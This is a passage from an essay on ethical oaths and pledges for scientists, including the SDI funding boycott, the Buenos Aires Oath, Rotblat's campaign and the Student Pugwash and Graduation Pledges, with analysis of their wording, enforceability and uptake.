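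King had seen his own department try to refuse military money. MIT wanted a new undergraduate programme in biotechnology, and the administration suggested asking the Navy to fund it. After several hours of debate, a majority of the biology faculty present voted against applying. At a second meeting, the chairman told them that the administration would look unfavourably on a refusal and that refusing would affect the department's budget the following year. The faculty then approved the application. A signed pledge might have helped some of them hold to their first vote, but it would not have made up for any budget cut.

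The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already banned the development of biological weapons, so signers were mostly promising not to help their governments break the law. It was harder to decide whether defensive research broke the pledge. King argued that offensive and defensive programmes need the same data, and that vaccine research paid for by the military has military goals "whether the individual investigators can perceive them or not". But an investigator who cannot perceive those goals does not *knowingly* further them, and so keeps the pledge as written. More than 800 American scientists had signed by October 1989. The organisers planned to present the signatures at a 1991 conference on the treaty and to call for better ways to verify that countries were obeying it.

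David Krieger of the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American disarmament group, wrote a much broader oath. Garcés Giraldo's list dates it to 1987, and Science for Peace to 1988. Scientists who take it promise never knowingly to contribute to "the creation of weapons or other tools of destruction", or to military systems that support such weapons. They also promise to place the good of the human species above that of any nation, to speak out against destructive research, and to educate their fellow citizens while "clearly distinguishing between fact and conjecture". The promise to separate fact from conjecture is unusual in an oath against weapons, and a good one, since campaigners on either side of the SDI debate could have presented conjecture as fact.

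Krieger's oath makes no exception for defence. A scientist who takes it cannot help build an anti-aircraft missile for a country under attack, and probably cannot work on the radar that guides it.

A later campaign was limited to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Four American organisations launched it at a scientific meeting in San Francisco in February 2001, according to Western States Legal Foundation's *Pledge Drive Asks Scientists and Engineers to Renounce Work on Nuclear* (2001). Signers of the pledge, reproduced in Los Alamos Study Group's *Pledge to Renounce Weapons of Mass Destruction*, promise never to take part in designing, developing, testing, producing, maintaining, targeting or using these weapons or their means of delivery. They also renounce research that they have "reason to believe" others will use for those purposes. This is stricter than "knowingly" because it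 also covers scientists who have good reason to believe their research will be used this way but avoid thinking about it. The sponsors wanted scientists to check where their research might lead, and rejected wilful ignorance as a defence.

The sponsors justified the narrower target by arguing that weapons of mass destruction cannot be used in a way that reliably spares civilians and neutral countries. They also hoped to leave weapons programmes without workers. Marylia Kelley, who led one of the four groups, said that if scientists and engineers refused to do the work, it would not happen however much money governments spent. The SDI boycott is evidence against this, since officials replaced the people who refused, and tens of thousands of Americans were working on nuclear weapons systems in 2001. The campaign collected about 18 signatures on its first day (Roberts, 2001, *Scientists urged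 to renounce arms work*). Andreas Toupadakis, a chemist who had quit the Livermore weapons laboratory a year earlier, hoped to reach graduate students before they took jobs they would regret. This was the right audience, because it is much easier to refuse a first job than to leave one in mid-career.

### The London oath

In 1987 the Institute for Social Inventions in London published a Hippocratic oath for scientists, engineers and executives, revised from a statement Meredith Thring first suggested in 1971. Those who take it vow to practise with "conscience and dignity" and to apply their skills with the "utmost respect" for the well-being of people, the planet and all its species. They also promise not to let nationality, politics, prejudice or material advancement "intervene between my work and this duty to present and future generations".

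Much of the oath comes from the Declaration of Geneva, with present and future generations replacing the patient. The oath does not mention weapons.

The Scientist's *Scientists Urged to Sign Ethics Oath* reported that eminent scientists had joined a radical group, the British Society for Social Responsibility in Science, to campaign for the oath. The first 19 signatories included three Nobel laureates: John Kendrew, president of the International Council of Scientific Unions; Abdus Salam, who directed a physics centre in Trieste; and Maurice Wilkins, who had worked on the structure of DNA. Most of the key staff at Auckland University later signed and ordered hundreds of copies for their students. The oath was still in circulation in 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, called for scientists to take such an oath. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists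 are told* replied that one already existed.

The drafters expected each discipline to add its own detailed code. Until then, the oath would depend on the consciences of those who swore it. Peter Lewis, a member of the working party, thought conscience was a strong restraint, since people who broke their word in secret would still know what they had done. Even the general wording caused trouble, because biologists who experiment on animals would find it awkward to pledge respect for all the earth's species. An alternative version refers to "the integrity of the natural world" instead.

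The institute took an interest in Robert Jungk's fund for scientists who left their jobs on ethical grounds. It also thought that if the oath became part of a profession's graduation ceremony, the professional association might put pressure on an employer who dismissed someone for keeping it. The association would need to show that the oath required the employee to refuse the work, which would be fairly easy if the employee had sworn never to work on missiles. With the London wording, the employer could reply that the missile protects humanity, and the association would have to argue about defence policy.

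### A notice printed on the paper

Eric Fawcett, the founding president of the Canadian group Science for Peace, and Peter Wills, a physicist in New Zealand, urged scientists to add a notice to every publication stating the author's wish that no agency gain a military advantage from it. They wanted to reach the people who use research as well as those who do it, and they asked anyone citing such a paper to attach a similar notice to their own.

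If everyone complied, the notice would spread by citation through a whole literature. But it only expresses a wish, and an arms laboratory can still read the published paper. The notice probably helps the author most, who can keep publishing openly without appearing indifferent to how armies use the results.

### Who can sign, and who can check

The boycott of SDI money was the easiest of these promises to check, because a grant has a named sponsor. The faculty at Tufts University arranged for the monthly journal to list research projects and mark the proposals that involved SDI funding, although only one such list had appeared by early 1988. Nobody could check the London oath this way. In 1986 around 90 scientists formed a group in favour of SDI, arguing that protecting people from nuclear attack made "good common and good moral sense". Both these scientists and the boycott's organisers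 could have taken the London oath sincerely.

A checkable promise excludes people who think some defence work is right, and it excludes more of them as the range of refused work widens. In the poll of physicists, more people approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber, so Krieger's oath would have excluded many scientists who were happy to refuse SDI money. Thousands signed the boycott because it committed them to little beyond what they already believed about one programme, but this also limited how long it lasted. By 1988 some of its organisers saw little point in collecting more names, and a pledge about SDI gives no guidance to a student offered a job on some other weapon.

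In *A Code of Ethics on Arms R&D for Scientists and Engineers*, Paldy proposed a middle course of refusing only research that violates international law or arms-control agreements. People who support national defence could accept this code, and it would give them a standard outside their own conscience. It would clearly rule out developing germ weapons. It would have been less help with SDI. A petition signed by 750 Canadian academics described SDI as a violation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but Reagan's officials read the treaty differently. The code would also permit work on any weapon that governments have not yet agreed to ban.

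Some institutions refuse military work on behalf of all their staff. The founding convention of CERN, the European physics laboratory, bars it from "work for military requirements", and many German universities have adopted "civil clauses" committing them to peaceful research. Such a rule is easier to enforce than a personal promise, but it also binds researchers who disagree with it. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) reports that the European Commission and some national governments have begun to question whether these clauses are still useful.

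Opinion has shifted among individual researchers as well. Elin Palm, who teaches research ethics at Linköping University in Sweden, still discusses the Uppsala Code with her doctoral students. She told Universitetsläraren that in recent years they have begun to react differently to the code's demand that researchers work for freedom and peace (*Great responsibility falls on researchers*, 2026).

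## The Buenos Aires Oath

Guillermo Lemarchand, a campaigner who estimated how many scientists worked for the military, finished the Buenos Aires Oath with his colleagues in April 1988. He had set out to write another promise to refuse military work, but the oath does not mention weapons. Scientists who take it promise to do only research that they themselves believe serves society and peace, so a weapons designer who believes this about their work can sincerely take it.

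The change happened during a few days of drafting. Jeremy Stone, who ran the arms-control group Federation of American Scientists, attended the discussions and described them a month later in *The Buenos Aires Oath* (Federation of American Scientists, 1988).

### The students' project

Lemarchand and most of his fellow organisers were young astrophysicists. Alberto Pedace, a biologist and activist, handled publicity and logistics. The group persuaded the University of Buenos Aires (UBA) and the Argentine government to support a week of talks, which ran for about ten hours a day and drew some 100 students. Topics included nuclear winter, Star Wars and the use of seismometers to detect underground bomb tests. Among the guests were two Soviet scientists, several Brazilians and the French president of the World Federation of Scientific Workers, an international body of scientists' associations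 and unions.

Accounts of the oath's origin, place and date differ. Garcés Giraldo, who relies on Lemarchand's later history, traces the oath to a 1986 meeting in San Miguel de Tucumán, Argentina. Stone does not mention that meeting, but he wrote that Lemarchand had wanted an oath "from the beginning". Garcés Giraldo also places the 1988 symposium in Tucumán and dates the oath to both 5 and 15 April. The organisers' proceedings, *International Symposium on Scientists, Peace and Disarmament* (Lemarchand and Pedace, 1988), give the place as Buenos Aires and the dates as 11–15 April, so the assembly must have proclaimed the oath on 15 April, the last day.

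Lemarchand's paper described earlier attempts to get an oath adopted in the United States, in the international physicians' movement and in Pugwash, an international movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. All of them had failed. He proposed a project to bind people ethically when they graduated, so that they would use their knowledge only for the benefit of mankind. According to Stone, the project originally had five points:

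1. Graduates would swear an oath.
2. Universities would eliminate courses that "proposed" destructive or harmful scientific techniques.
3. The organisers would study a programme of peace education with the help of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and science.
4. They would work out ways to make scientists aware of their responsibilities.
5. They would limit access to educational media for people "presently involved in bellicose activities".

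The second point was dropped because of the word "proposed", since a lecturer who explains how explosives work, for example, may not be proposing that anyone use them. The fifth, which Lemarchand had expected to lose, raised free speech problems. It was also hard to define, because it was unclear whether a physicist with a Navy grant would count as involved in bellicose activities. Both points would have restricted what other people could teach or broadcast, whereas the oath would restrict only those who took it.

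### Oaths at Latin American graduations

Argentine students could already swear a professional oath and an oath to support the fatherland when they graduated. Stone thought it natural for them to feel that scientists needed their own oath, but thought the idea would not occur to American students.

Social science graduates at UBA still take an oath. According to the university's guide *Retiro del diploma* (2025), they choose one of five formulas on an online form before the ceremony. They can swear by the fatherland; by God and the fatherland; by God, the Gospels and the fatherland; by the welfare of humanity and the Argentine constitution; or by the constitution and the democratic rights of the people. None of the five, as listed, includes a professional duty. The wording is more specific for engineers at UNER, another Argentine university, who swear to fulfil all the duties that professional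 ethics imposes on them (Facultad de Ingeniería, UNER, *Opciones de juramentos para graduados de las carreras de grado y pregrado*).

A university that already offers a choice of oaths can add another without organising a new ceremony or forcing anyone to take it. Lemarchand's group therefore had an advantage over Haultain, who had to create an occasion for the Canadian engineers' oath. But the custom has not been continuous everywhere. UNLP's *Acto de jura de práctica y entrega de títulos simbólicos a Graduados* reports that an agronomy and forestry faculty in La Plata swore in 30 graduates after a gap of more than 40 years.

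Some people at the symposium also disliked the existing oaths. Patricia Morales, who ran the journal Ethics and Science, said that social scientists swore on the Bible and for the fatherland, and that these pledges were "obsolete now". She wanted social scientists to have something like the Hippocratic Oath too. Argentina was under military rule until 1983, which may have made an oath to the fatherland less attractive to students campaigning for disarmament.

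A Brazilian participant told Stone that universities in Brazil might have one student in each class take the new oath on stage on behalf of the others, and that anyone who objected could opt out. This would produce many oath-takers with little effort, but many of them would never have said the words or decided whether to accept them. Henk ten Have, whom Garcés Giraldo quotes, valued oaths because they get people personally involved through a public commitment, and a graduate who only watches a classmate swear makes much less of a commitment.

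### From refusing weapons to following conscience

Lemarchand and the other astrophysicists originally wanted scientists to promise not to take part in military activities. Stone thought such oaths normally failed because of this demand, which could win over pacifists but not the main body of scientists.

He added that supporters of a pacifist oath would have trouble explaining the conduct of Albert Einstein, a famous lover of peace who recommended building an atomic bomb. Einstein feared that Germany would get one first. His example shows that someone who hated war could conclude, from what he knew at the time, that his side needed a terrible weapon. It does not prove that scientists should be willing to work on weapons, because Einstein may have been mistaken. The example was also awkward for the campaign because Irving Lerch counts Einstein among the supporters of an oath for scientists.

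Some members of the drafting committee suggested prohibiting only work on weapons of mass destruction, so that scientists in the armed forces could sign. This narrower promise would have been fairly easy to check and acceptable to many people who believe in national defence. But it would not have resolved Einstein's case, because his recommendation concerned a weapon of that kind.

The working group finally rejected what Stone called a "scientific pacifist" oath in favour of an "ethical" one. Lemarchand told the conference that the group had chosen wording meant to "raise consciousness" rather than "a more committed pledge".

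Most of the discussion in the drafting sessions was about simplifying the text. One proposed substitute had scientists state only that they would consider the consequences of their acts. The group shelved it, reasoning that other institutions or countries could later simplify a rich text for their own purposes but could not enrich a simple one. This is doubtful, because a university that can delete a clause can also add one. The shelved version would have been easier to say aloud and remember, and it included the only definite task in the adopted oath, which was to consider consequences.

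### The English text

The English version is one 88-word sentence. It begins with the scientist's awareness that research can harm people, now or later, "in the absence of ethical control". The rest of the sentence is entirely about the scientist's own judgement, although ethical control could include laws and review committees.

The scientist then pledges never to use his or her abilities "merely for remuneration or prestige", or "only" on the instruction of employers or political leaders. The words "merely" and "only" make the pledge much easier to accept, because a physicist at an arms company can still take a large salary, and an army chemist can still follow orders, as long as each has another reason for doing the work.

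The other reason has to be a "personal belief" that the research is "truly in the best interests of society and peace". The scientist promises to work "solely" from this belief and from social responsibility. That is hard to reconcile with "merely", since people who work partly for money are not working solely from belief. Hardly any employed scientist could keep the promise if "solely" were taken literally. The more sensible reading is that scientists must believe in the benefit of their research before they do it, but may also have other motives.

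"Best interests" is also a demanding phrase. A chemist who develops a slightly better hair dye may think it harmless and even useful without believing it is the best thing a chemist could do for society. The drafters presumably did not mean to rule out such work. "Society" is vague, because it could mean the scientist's own country or all of humanity, and the two may have different interests in a new missile. Krieger's oath, written at about the same time, avoided this problem by placing the good of the species above that of any nation.

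The scientist must base the belief on "my own knowledge" and on considering the circumstances and possible consequences of the work. The shelved version also set this definite task. The word "circumstances" allows for Einstein's decision. But the text sets no standard for how carefully scientists must think, and it does not require them to find out anything new. A scientist who spends an evening wondering about a project meets the requirement, as does one who spends a month investigating the sponsor.

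The promise covers only the scientist's own research. It does not require the scientist to publish, warn the public, object to a colleague's project or report results honestly.

### The Spanish version

The Spanish text that Garcés Giraldo prints differs from the English one by more than ordinary translation would explain:

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A statement by one scientist | A question to a group of graduates |
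| Who should benefit | Society | Humanity |
| Promise about the research | The scientist believes it is beneficial | It will be beneficial |
| Absolute limit | None | Never to serve ends that harm human dignity |
| Basis for judgement | The scientist's own knowledge | "Genuine knowledge" of the surrounding situation |
| Consequence of a breach | None mentioned | The graduate's conscience demands an answer |

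The question begins "¿Juráis...?" ("Do you swear...?"), which suits a ceremony at which an official addresses the whole class. It ends with the hope that, if the graduates fail to keep the oath, their conscience will call them to account. Argentine oaths traditionally call on God and the fatherland to do this, so the drafters kept the familiar ending but substituted conscience.

The Spanish version is stricter than the English in several ways. A graduate swears that the research *will be* for the benefit of humanity and in favour of peace, so on a literal reading even an honest mistake would break the promise. The drafters cannot have quite intended this, because the text later allows graduates to follow their personal convictions. The Spanish version also refers to "genuine knowledge", which gives graduates a reason to investigate a project before joining it, whereas under the English text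 they can rely on what they already know.

The clause on human dignity is the Spanish version's biggest improvement on the English one. A doctor who experimented on prisoners in the sincere belief that the results would help society could claim to have kept the English oath. That claim would be much harder to make under the Spanish version, because such experiments violate the prisoners' dignity whatever the doctor believes. People disagree about what else violates human dignity, but the clause allows colleagues to debate more than whether the scientist was sincere.

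Some words seem to be missing from the last part of the question as Garcés Giraldo prints it. Graduates promise not to put first the "remuneration of employers or political leaders", which makes little sense because politicians' pay would not tempt them. His summary just before the text lists pay, prestige and subordination to the will of employers or political leaders as separate temptations. The full version probably separated them too, much like the English one.

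### An invitation to work on radar

At one drafting session F. Cernusci, an Argentine scientist, spoke about colleagues he had seen working with the military at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during the Second World War. According to Stone, the military gave them ranks and assigned them to "think". When they complained that they were bored and could think of nothing, their superiors told them to persevere. One colleague eventually ordered huge numbers of aluminium toothpicks. The military bought them and shipped them to England, where aircraft dropped them to confuse German radar.

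Suppose that in 1941 a laboratory invites a physicist who has taken the Buenos Aires Oath to join its radar research. Radar can warn a city that bombers are coming, and the physicist believes that a German victory would be a disaster for society and for any lasting peace. The physicist considers what the equipment might do and accepts, without breaking the oath.

A second physicist receives the same invitation and knows the same facts. Radar can also help a bomber crew find a city through cloud, and this physicist expects the Allies to use it to kill civilians. The physicist therefore declines, having concluded that the research is not in the best interests of society and peace, and also keeps the oath.

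The human dignity clause in the Spanish version might influence the two physicists' thinking, but it would not settle their disagreement. The one who declined could argue that bombing civilians violates their dignity, and the one who accepted could reply that Nazi rule would violate the dignity of many more people.

A third physicist joins for the salary and never thinks about the consequences. Only this physicist has broken the promise, though an observer in the laboratory couldn't tell them apart from the one who accepted after careful thought.

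The oath restricts the research that scientists do but never obliges them to do any. A physicist who stays out of the war because radar work bores him does not break the oath, even if people die as a result. A general duty to humanity, such as Popper's, could count against his staying out.

The scientists in Cernusci's story who were assigned to think had no project to assess when they accepted their posts. They could judge whether the war was just, and perhaps whether they trusted the people in charge, but not the consequences of aluminium toothpicks that nobody had yet thought of. To keep the oath, they would have had to judge each new idea as it came up, when they already had a rank and a superior. The oath's phrase "the scientific or technical research I undertake" can cover these later decisions, but a new graduate could easily take it to mean only the choice of a job.

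Ten Have, quoted by Garcés Giraldo, wrote that an oath should appeal to principles that can apply to everyone in similar circumstances. The Buenos Aires Oath meets this condition if the principle is to think before acting and then follow one's conscience, but not if the principle is expected to prescribe a particular action, since the first two physicists were in the same circumstances and did opposite things.

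### Legay's objections

Jean-Marie Legay, president of the World Federation of Scientific Workers, told the drafters that scientists should not adopt any oath. He argued that an oath would "wash the hands of the political authorities" and place all responsibility on scientists, who in his view were "powerless". He also asked how anyone could prove that a scientist had broken one.

Stone was unimpressed by the speech, which he took as a sign of how inactive the federation had become. He suggested that it perhaps also reflected Legay's being a lawyer rather than a natural scientist. Legay's objections would be no weaker coming from a lawyer, and Stone was almost certainly wrong about his profession. Pavé (2013), in *Jean-Marie Legay, le scientifique, l’humaniste et le novateur*, remembers a man of that name who trained as an agronomist, studied silkworms and went to Lyon in 1962 to set up a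 laboratory of biometry, the use of statistics in biology. The laboratory's own *General presentation* (LBBE) also credits him as its founder. Neither source mentions the federation, so the identification depends on his name and nationality, but there is unlikely to have been a second prominent Frenchman of that name in scientific circles.

One can reply that scientists can accept responsibility without reducing that of politicians. If a minister orders a nerve gas and a chemist makes it, both are responsible. Similarly, the doctor's promise in the Declaration of Geneva to resist threats does not excuse a government that makes those threats.

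Scientists at the symposium also showed that an oath need not distract them from pressing governments. Argentina and Brazil both had nuclear programmes. Their physics societies had jointly called for civilian control and wanted each country to inspect the other's installations. At the meeting, physicists from both countries agreed to urge each society to set up a commission on how to oversee nuclear research through inspections and keep parliaments informed. Fernando de Souza-Barros, a former president of the Brazilian society, described a petition that had collected 60,000 signatures in 1987 for a ban on nuclear weapons in Brazil's constitution.

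Legay's worry is more convincing if a government wants to use the oath as cover. A minister could announce that every scientist in the weapons programme had sworn to work only for society and peace. This might well be true, since the scientists need only sincerely believe that their work serves those ends. The minister could not use an oath that ruled out the weapon by name in this way.

The boycott of Star Wars research funding did not stop the research, but it attracted attention because its organisers could count the people who had refused. The Buenos Aires Oath gives scientists less influence than a specific pledge would, because nobody can count those who quietly turn down a job for reasons of conscience.

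Legay's question about proof is harder to answer for this oath than for most. Without a confession or an incriminating letter, it would be almost impossible to show that a scientist had broken the English version, because an accuser would have to prove that the scientist did not really believe in the research or had not thought about it. A pledge to refuse a particular grant does not have this problem. By dropping the ban on military work to attract more scientists, the drafters therefore strengthened Legay's objection. They can only reply that they never intended to police anyone, which fits Lemarchand's remark about raising consciousness.

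### Signatories and universities

The broader wording attracted people with very different views on weapons. Garcés Giraldo names six prominent signatories: the physicists Abdus Salam, Sheldon Glashow and Victor Weisskopf, the astronomer Carl Sagan, the Argentine philosopher Mario Bunge, and Linus Pauling, who had won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace. Pauling had campaigned against nuclear tests, while Weisskopf had helped to develop the atomic bomb at Los Alamos. Because the oath did not rule out all military work, Weisskopf could sign it without disowning that part of his career.

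Garcés Giraldo writes that scientific organisations in various countries quickly welcomed the oath, and that it has been translated into Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Swedish and German, among other languages. He does not name the organisations or give the total number of signatures. Science for Peace printed the oath alongside Krieger's and the London one, and thought it "may prove to be the one that endures". Chandler Davis, a member of Science for Peace, based an oath for mathematicians on the Buenos Aires text the same year.

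All this shows endorsement of the oath, but it is much less clear whether universities have used it at graduation, as Lemarchand wanted. The Brazilian arrangement with one student on stage was only a plan when Stone heard about it, and there is no confirmation that any Brazilian university carried it out.

The University of Buenos Aires (UBA) is the most likely institution to use the oath, since it supported the symposium. Morales hoped for a Hippocratic oath for social scientists, but UBA's social science graduates cannot currently choose this one. They can choose only from five formulas that the governing council has approved, and they cannot change the wording. In the closest formula, graduates swear by the welfare of humanity and the constitution, but it contains nothing about research or its consequences.

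This does not settle the matter for physicists, because a faculty can have its own oath. The pharmacy faculty traces its oath to the Declaration of Geneva and to a university resolution of November 1969 (Facultad de Farmacia y Bioquímica, UBA, *Fórmula de Juramento para Egresados*, 2021). Under the university's statute, the dean administers the oath to graduates and hands over their diplomas, as the dean of the engineering faculty noted in a speech to new engineers (FIUBA, 2014). The faculty of exact and natural sciences, where physicists graduate, could therefore have sought approval for the Buenos Aires Oath, as the pharmacists did for theirs. It is unconfirmed whether it did, or whether its graduates can choose the oath now.

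The best place to look for a list of universities is the volume on the oath that Lemarchand edited for UNESCO in 2010. But any list in it would come from the oath's principal author. A faculty's own ceremony records would be better evidence of how many graduates chose the oath.

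## Rotblat's proposal and the pledges made at graduation

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, probably did more than anyone to publicise the idea of an oath for scientists. He joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, because he thought the work necessary while Germany was trying to build its own bomb. When he learned that the German project had failed, he resigned and became a lifelong campaigner for disarmament, according to Milne and Hinde's *Joseph Rotblat 1908-2005* (2005). He co-founded Pugwash and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with it in 1995. Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009) traces his belief in an oath to a teacher named Wertenstein, who convinced him that scientists always bear responsibility for the consequences of their work.

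### Rotblat's campaign

Rotblat appealed to scientists as well as governments in his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech* (1995). He called for guidelines on ethical conduct, "perhaps in the form of a voluntary Hippocratic Oath", which he thought would be most valuable to young scientists starting their careers. He also read out a statement by Hans Bethe, a senior surviving member of the Manhattan Project, who asked scientists in all countries to stop developing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

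*Do scientists need an equivalent of the Hippocratic Oath* (Woodley and Ullah, 2012) says that Rotblat was the first to suggest such an oath, but Popper had proposed one decades earlier, in 1968. Rotblat did not claim to be first. He said in his lecture that he was heartened to see an American student group, Student Pugwash, taking up the idea.

Rotblat repeated the call in December 1997, at a meeting on science and responsibility that British Pugwash held at the Royal Society in London. Physics World's *Nobel Prize winner calls for ethics oath* (1997) reported that Jack Boag, of the Institute of Cancer Research, pointed out from the audience that Student Pugwash was already promoting an oath. By 1999 Rotblat was recommending the students' text. That summer he spoke at the World Conference on Science in Hungary, and on 19 November he argued for the pledge in the journal *Science*. Scientists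 and administrators from around the world contacted him after the Hungarian speech, according to Times Higher Education's *Rotblat pushes for an ethics oath* (1999), and he had informal talks with members of the Royal Society.

Rotblat admitted that the pledge would hardly be binding. He valued it as a symbol that might get graduates thinking, and he believed universities would first have to offer courses on ethics. The pledge was the mildest of the measures he proposed. In *The social conscience of scientists* (Rotblat, 1999), he called for national academies to set up committees to examine whether research projects could cause long-term harm, starting with genetic engineering. In a later speech, *Science and Human Values* (Rotblat, 2003), he called for laws to protect whistle-blowers and suggested a body that could stop scientists from practising, as the General Medical Council can with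 doctors. This body was meant to deal with scientists who publicise unsound results, so it would have enforced research integrity rather than the pledge.

In 2001, a committee of the AAAS, the American science association, decided not to pursue an oath. Rotblat told Farrar that the decision was a blow, but that the support of young scientists encouraged him. He died in August 2005.

### The Student Pugwash pledge

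Jeff Leifer and other students at the University of California in San Diego founded the American student group in 1979, according to ISYP, the international network of such groups. Its pledge has four parts:

1. Signers promise to work for a better world, in which people use science and technology "in socially responsible ways".
2. They will not use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment".
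3. Throughout their careers, they will consider the "ethical implications" of their work before they act.
4. They accept that the demands on them "may be great", and sign because they see individual responsibility as "the first step on the path to peace".

The opening promise is the only one that requires signers to do some good. A physicist who stays out of a just war from boredom does not break the Buenos Aires Oath, but would find it harder to claim to be working for a better world. The promise is also too vague for anyone to say when a signer has broken it. The third part lasts for a whole career, so it still applies if a project changes after a scientist joins it. But it requires signers only to consider the ethics of their work, so someone who does this and then goes ahead with the project regardless has kept the promise. The last part gives a reason for signing and warns that keeping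 the pledge may be hard.

The second part is therefore the pledge's only prohibition. Because it concerns the signer's *education*, it covers managing, teaching and selling as well as research. But it prohibits only purposes "intended" to do harm.

### Harm that nobody intends

Suppose an engineer designs the cooling system for a power station, knowing that its warm waste water will kill most of the fish in a river. She and her employer would both be pleased if the fish survived. She foresees the harm but does not intend it, so she has not broken her promise.

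Most environmental damage is a side effect of work done for other reasons. Power companies burn coal to sell electricity, and this warms the climate. Hardly anyone sets out to harm the environment, except armies that strip forests to expose an enemy. In both 1999 and 2003, Rotblat drew attention to the pledge's mention of the environment, but the word "intended" excludes most environmental damage from the pledge.

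The distinction between intended and foreseen harm is part of a long-standing ethical doctrine, the doctrine of double effect. RRM Academy's *The principle of double effect in ethics* lists the doctrine's other conditions: the act must be good or neutral in itself, the bad effect must not be the means of producing the good one, there must be a proportionately serious reason for allowing the harm, and there must be no less troubling way to achieve the same good. The pledge includes only the condition about intention. If the engineer could save the fish by adding a cheap cooling tower, her design would fail the doctrine's test but comply with the pledge's ban. The third part of the pledge would require her to consider the fish, but only the vague promise to work for a better world would count against ignoring them.

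Whether the pledge permits weapons work depends on whether its ban concerns the scientist's own intentions or the purpose of the weapons. A physicist who maintains nuclear warheads may hope that they will prevent a war and never explode. This job may be allowed under the first reading, but it is forbidden under the second, because warheads deter an enemy only by threatening to kill people. Rotblat evidently read the ban the second way, since he wrote that the pledge was incompatible with careers related to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

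In a 2002 reply to Rotblat for the Nobel Prize website, the biologist Lewis Wolpert argued that the pledge would stop scientists from working for the army or the defence industry. That reading is too broad, because an army doctor who studies malaria does not intend to harm anyone. But Wolpert was right that the ban goes well beyond weapons of mass destruction. Someone who designs ordinary artillery shells for a country under attack intends them to harm the attackers, and the pledge makes no exception for justified harm. The pledge is therefore strict about national defence and lenient about pollution, which is probably not what many of its signers had in mind.

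Other texts do not use the word. Rotblat quoted an oath adopted by the European Physical Society, in which scientists promise to do nothing that "in my view is to the obvious detriment of the human race". This wording covers harmful side effects if they are obvious enough. Scientists who later find others using their work to humanity's detriment must also "endeavour to stop these developments". The American weapons pledge of 2001, which has a stricter "reason to believe" test, also omits the word. According to the Acronym Institute, Rotblat was among the first to sign that pledge.

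The word "intended" does protect the Student Pugwash pledge from the common objection that scientists cannot always foresee how their work will be used. A scientist whose discovery is misused decades later, in a way nobody foresaw, has not broken it. In January 2000 McGill Reporter's *At issue* (2000) asked four scientists at McGill University in Montreal about Rotblat's campaign, which it described as a promise to "do no harm", and all four were sceptical. Lawrence Mysak, who studied the atmosphere and oceans, worried that an oath would constrain chance discoveries. He noted that harmless research in nuclear physics had led to the bomb, while wartime radar now makes navigation safer and fallout from hydrogen bomb tests had helped scientists to detect deep ocean currents. The geneticist Patricia Tonin added that people may not recognise harmful uses until long after a discovery. These are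 good reasons not to promise that one's work will never do harm.

### The Graduation Pledge

According to Uppsala University's *The Humboldt Pledge*, students Matt Nicodemus and Jenny Berman drafted the pledge at Humboldt State University in northern California in 1987, drawing on the work of Charles Schwartz, a physicist at Berkeley. In the original version, graduates promised to "thoroughly investigate" how any job they were considering would affect society and the environment, and to weigh this in their decision.

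In 1970, Schwartz had required students in a physics class to take an oath of his own, affirming that science should enhance life and not harm people and promising to uphold this principle in their work. The university's chancellor formally reprimanded him for this, according to UC Davis' *Some Pledges for Scientists and Engineers*. The Humboldt students made their pledge voluntary and sought approval first. In late April 1987, 58% of students who voted wanted it at graduation. The faculty senate unanimously endorsed the option on 5 May, less than two weeks before the ceremony, according to Cal Poly Humboldt's *History* (the university has since changed its name). The Context Institute reported that graduates could sign the pledge on stage or take it home, and that the student government voted in 1988 to include it in all future ceremonies.

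The current version is slightly weaker because graduates promise to "explore" the consequences of a job instead of investigating them thoroughly. It is also broader, because they promise to try to improve the social and environmental record of any organisation they work for. The engineer at the power station would have to find out about the fish before accepting the job, and once there she would have to press for the cooling tower. The pledge rules out no employer, so she could still take the job if the company refused, and a graduate could even join an arms manufacturer after weighing the consequences. Students decide for themselves what counts as responsible, according to *Join the Graduation Pledge Alliance* (2011) from PHENND, a network of colleges in Philadelphia.

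*Graduation Pledge of Social and Environmental Responsibility*, from the International Association of Universities, describes signers who turned down jobs they were uncomfortable with, promoted recycling at work, removed racist language from a training manual and worked for gender parity in school athletics. These acts are more modest than refusing to build a bomb, but many more graduates will have the chance to do them. The examples cannot show whether the same people would have acted differently without the pledge.

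### How many signed, and who still does

Only rough figures exist for how many people have taken the Student Pugwash pledge. In 2003 Rotblat referred to thousands of young scientists in several countries. Student Pugwash USA's *The Pugwash Pledge* also puts the number in the thousands, for the 1990s and 2000s, but does not give a count of campuses.

Student Pugwash USA has since relaunched the pledge in a far more demanding form. Candidates study for eight to ten hours, write an essay of 1,000 to 2,000 words or make something equivalent, and submit their own version of the text. The group judges how much commitment the work shows. It can return weak submissions for revision or award the pledge with honours, and it may ask candidates a year later whether the pledge changed anything. The group also promotes a utilitarian approach to ethics, which judges acts by how much they increase the common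 good and reduce suffering. On that view, unintended harm matters as much as intended harm, so a candidate who accepts it would have good reason to rewrite the pledge's sentence about intentions.

Probably few people have completed the course. The latest news on the group's website dates from February 2022. Signing British Pugwash's *The Student / Young Pugwash Oath* takes only a short online form, but its counter stands at 53.

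The Graduation Pledge spread much further. Manchester College in Indiana joined in 1988 and took over coordination in 1996. The GW Hatchet's *Pledging social responsibility* (2001) reported that thousands of graduates at more than 50 colleges were taking it in January 2001. PHENND's *Graduation Pledge of Social and Environmental Responsibility* (2002) reported that students at over a hundred colleges had used it "at some level" by May 2002, and an undated article in the GFM Archives puts the number at roughly 130. The larger figures may include colleges where a few students organised a table for a year or two, so they do not show that a hundred universities made the pledge part of their ceremonies.

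The best count comes from Humboldt, where the organisers collected 948 signatures in 2011–12, 6.5% more than the year before (AASHE, *Graduation Pledge*, 2013). At that rate a single campus would produce more than 9,000 signatures in a decade, and the national total is probably well above that of the Student Pugwash pledge. AASHE, an association that rates colleges on sustainability, gave Humboldt a quarter of a point for running the pledge, so colleges had a small incentive to offer one.

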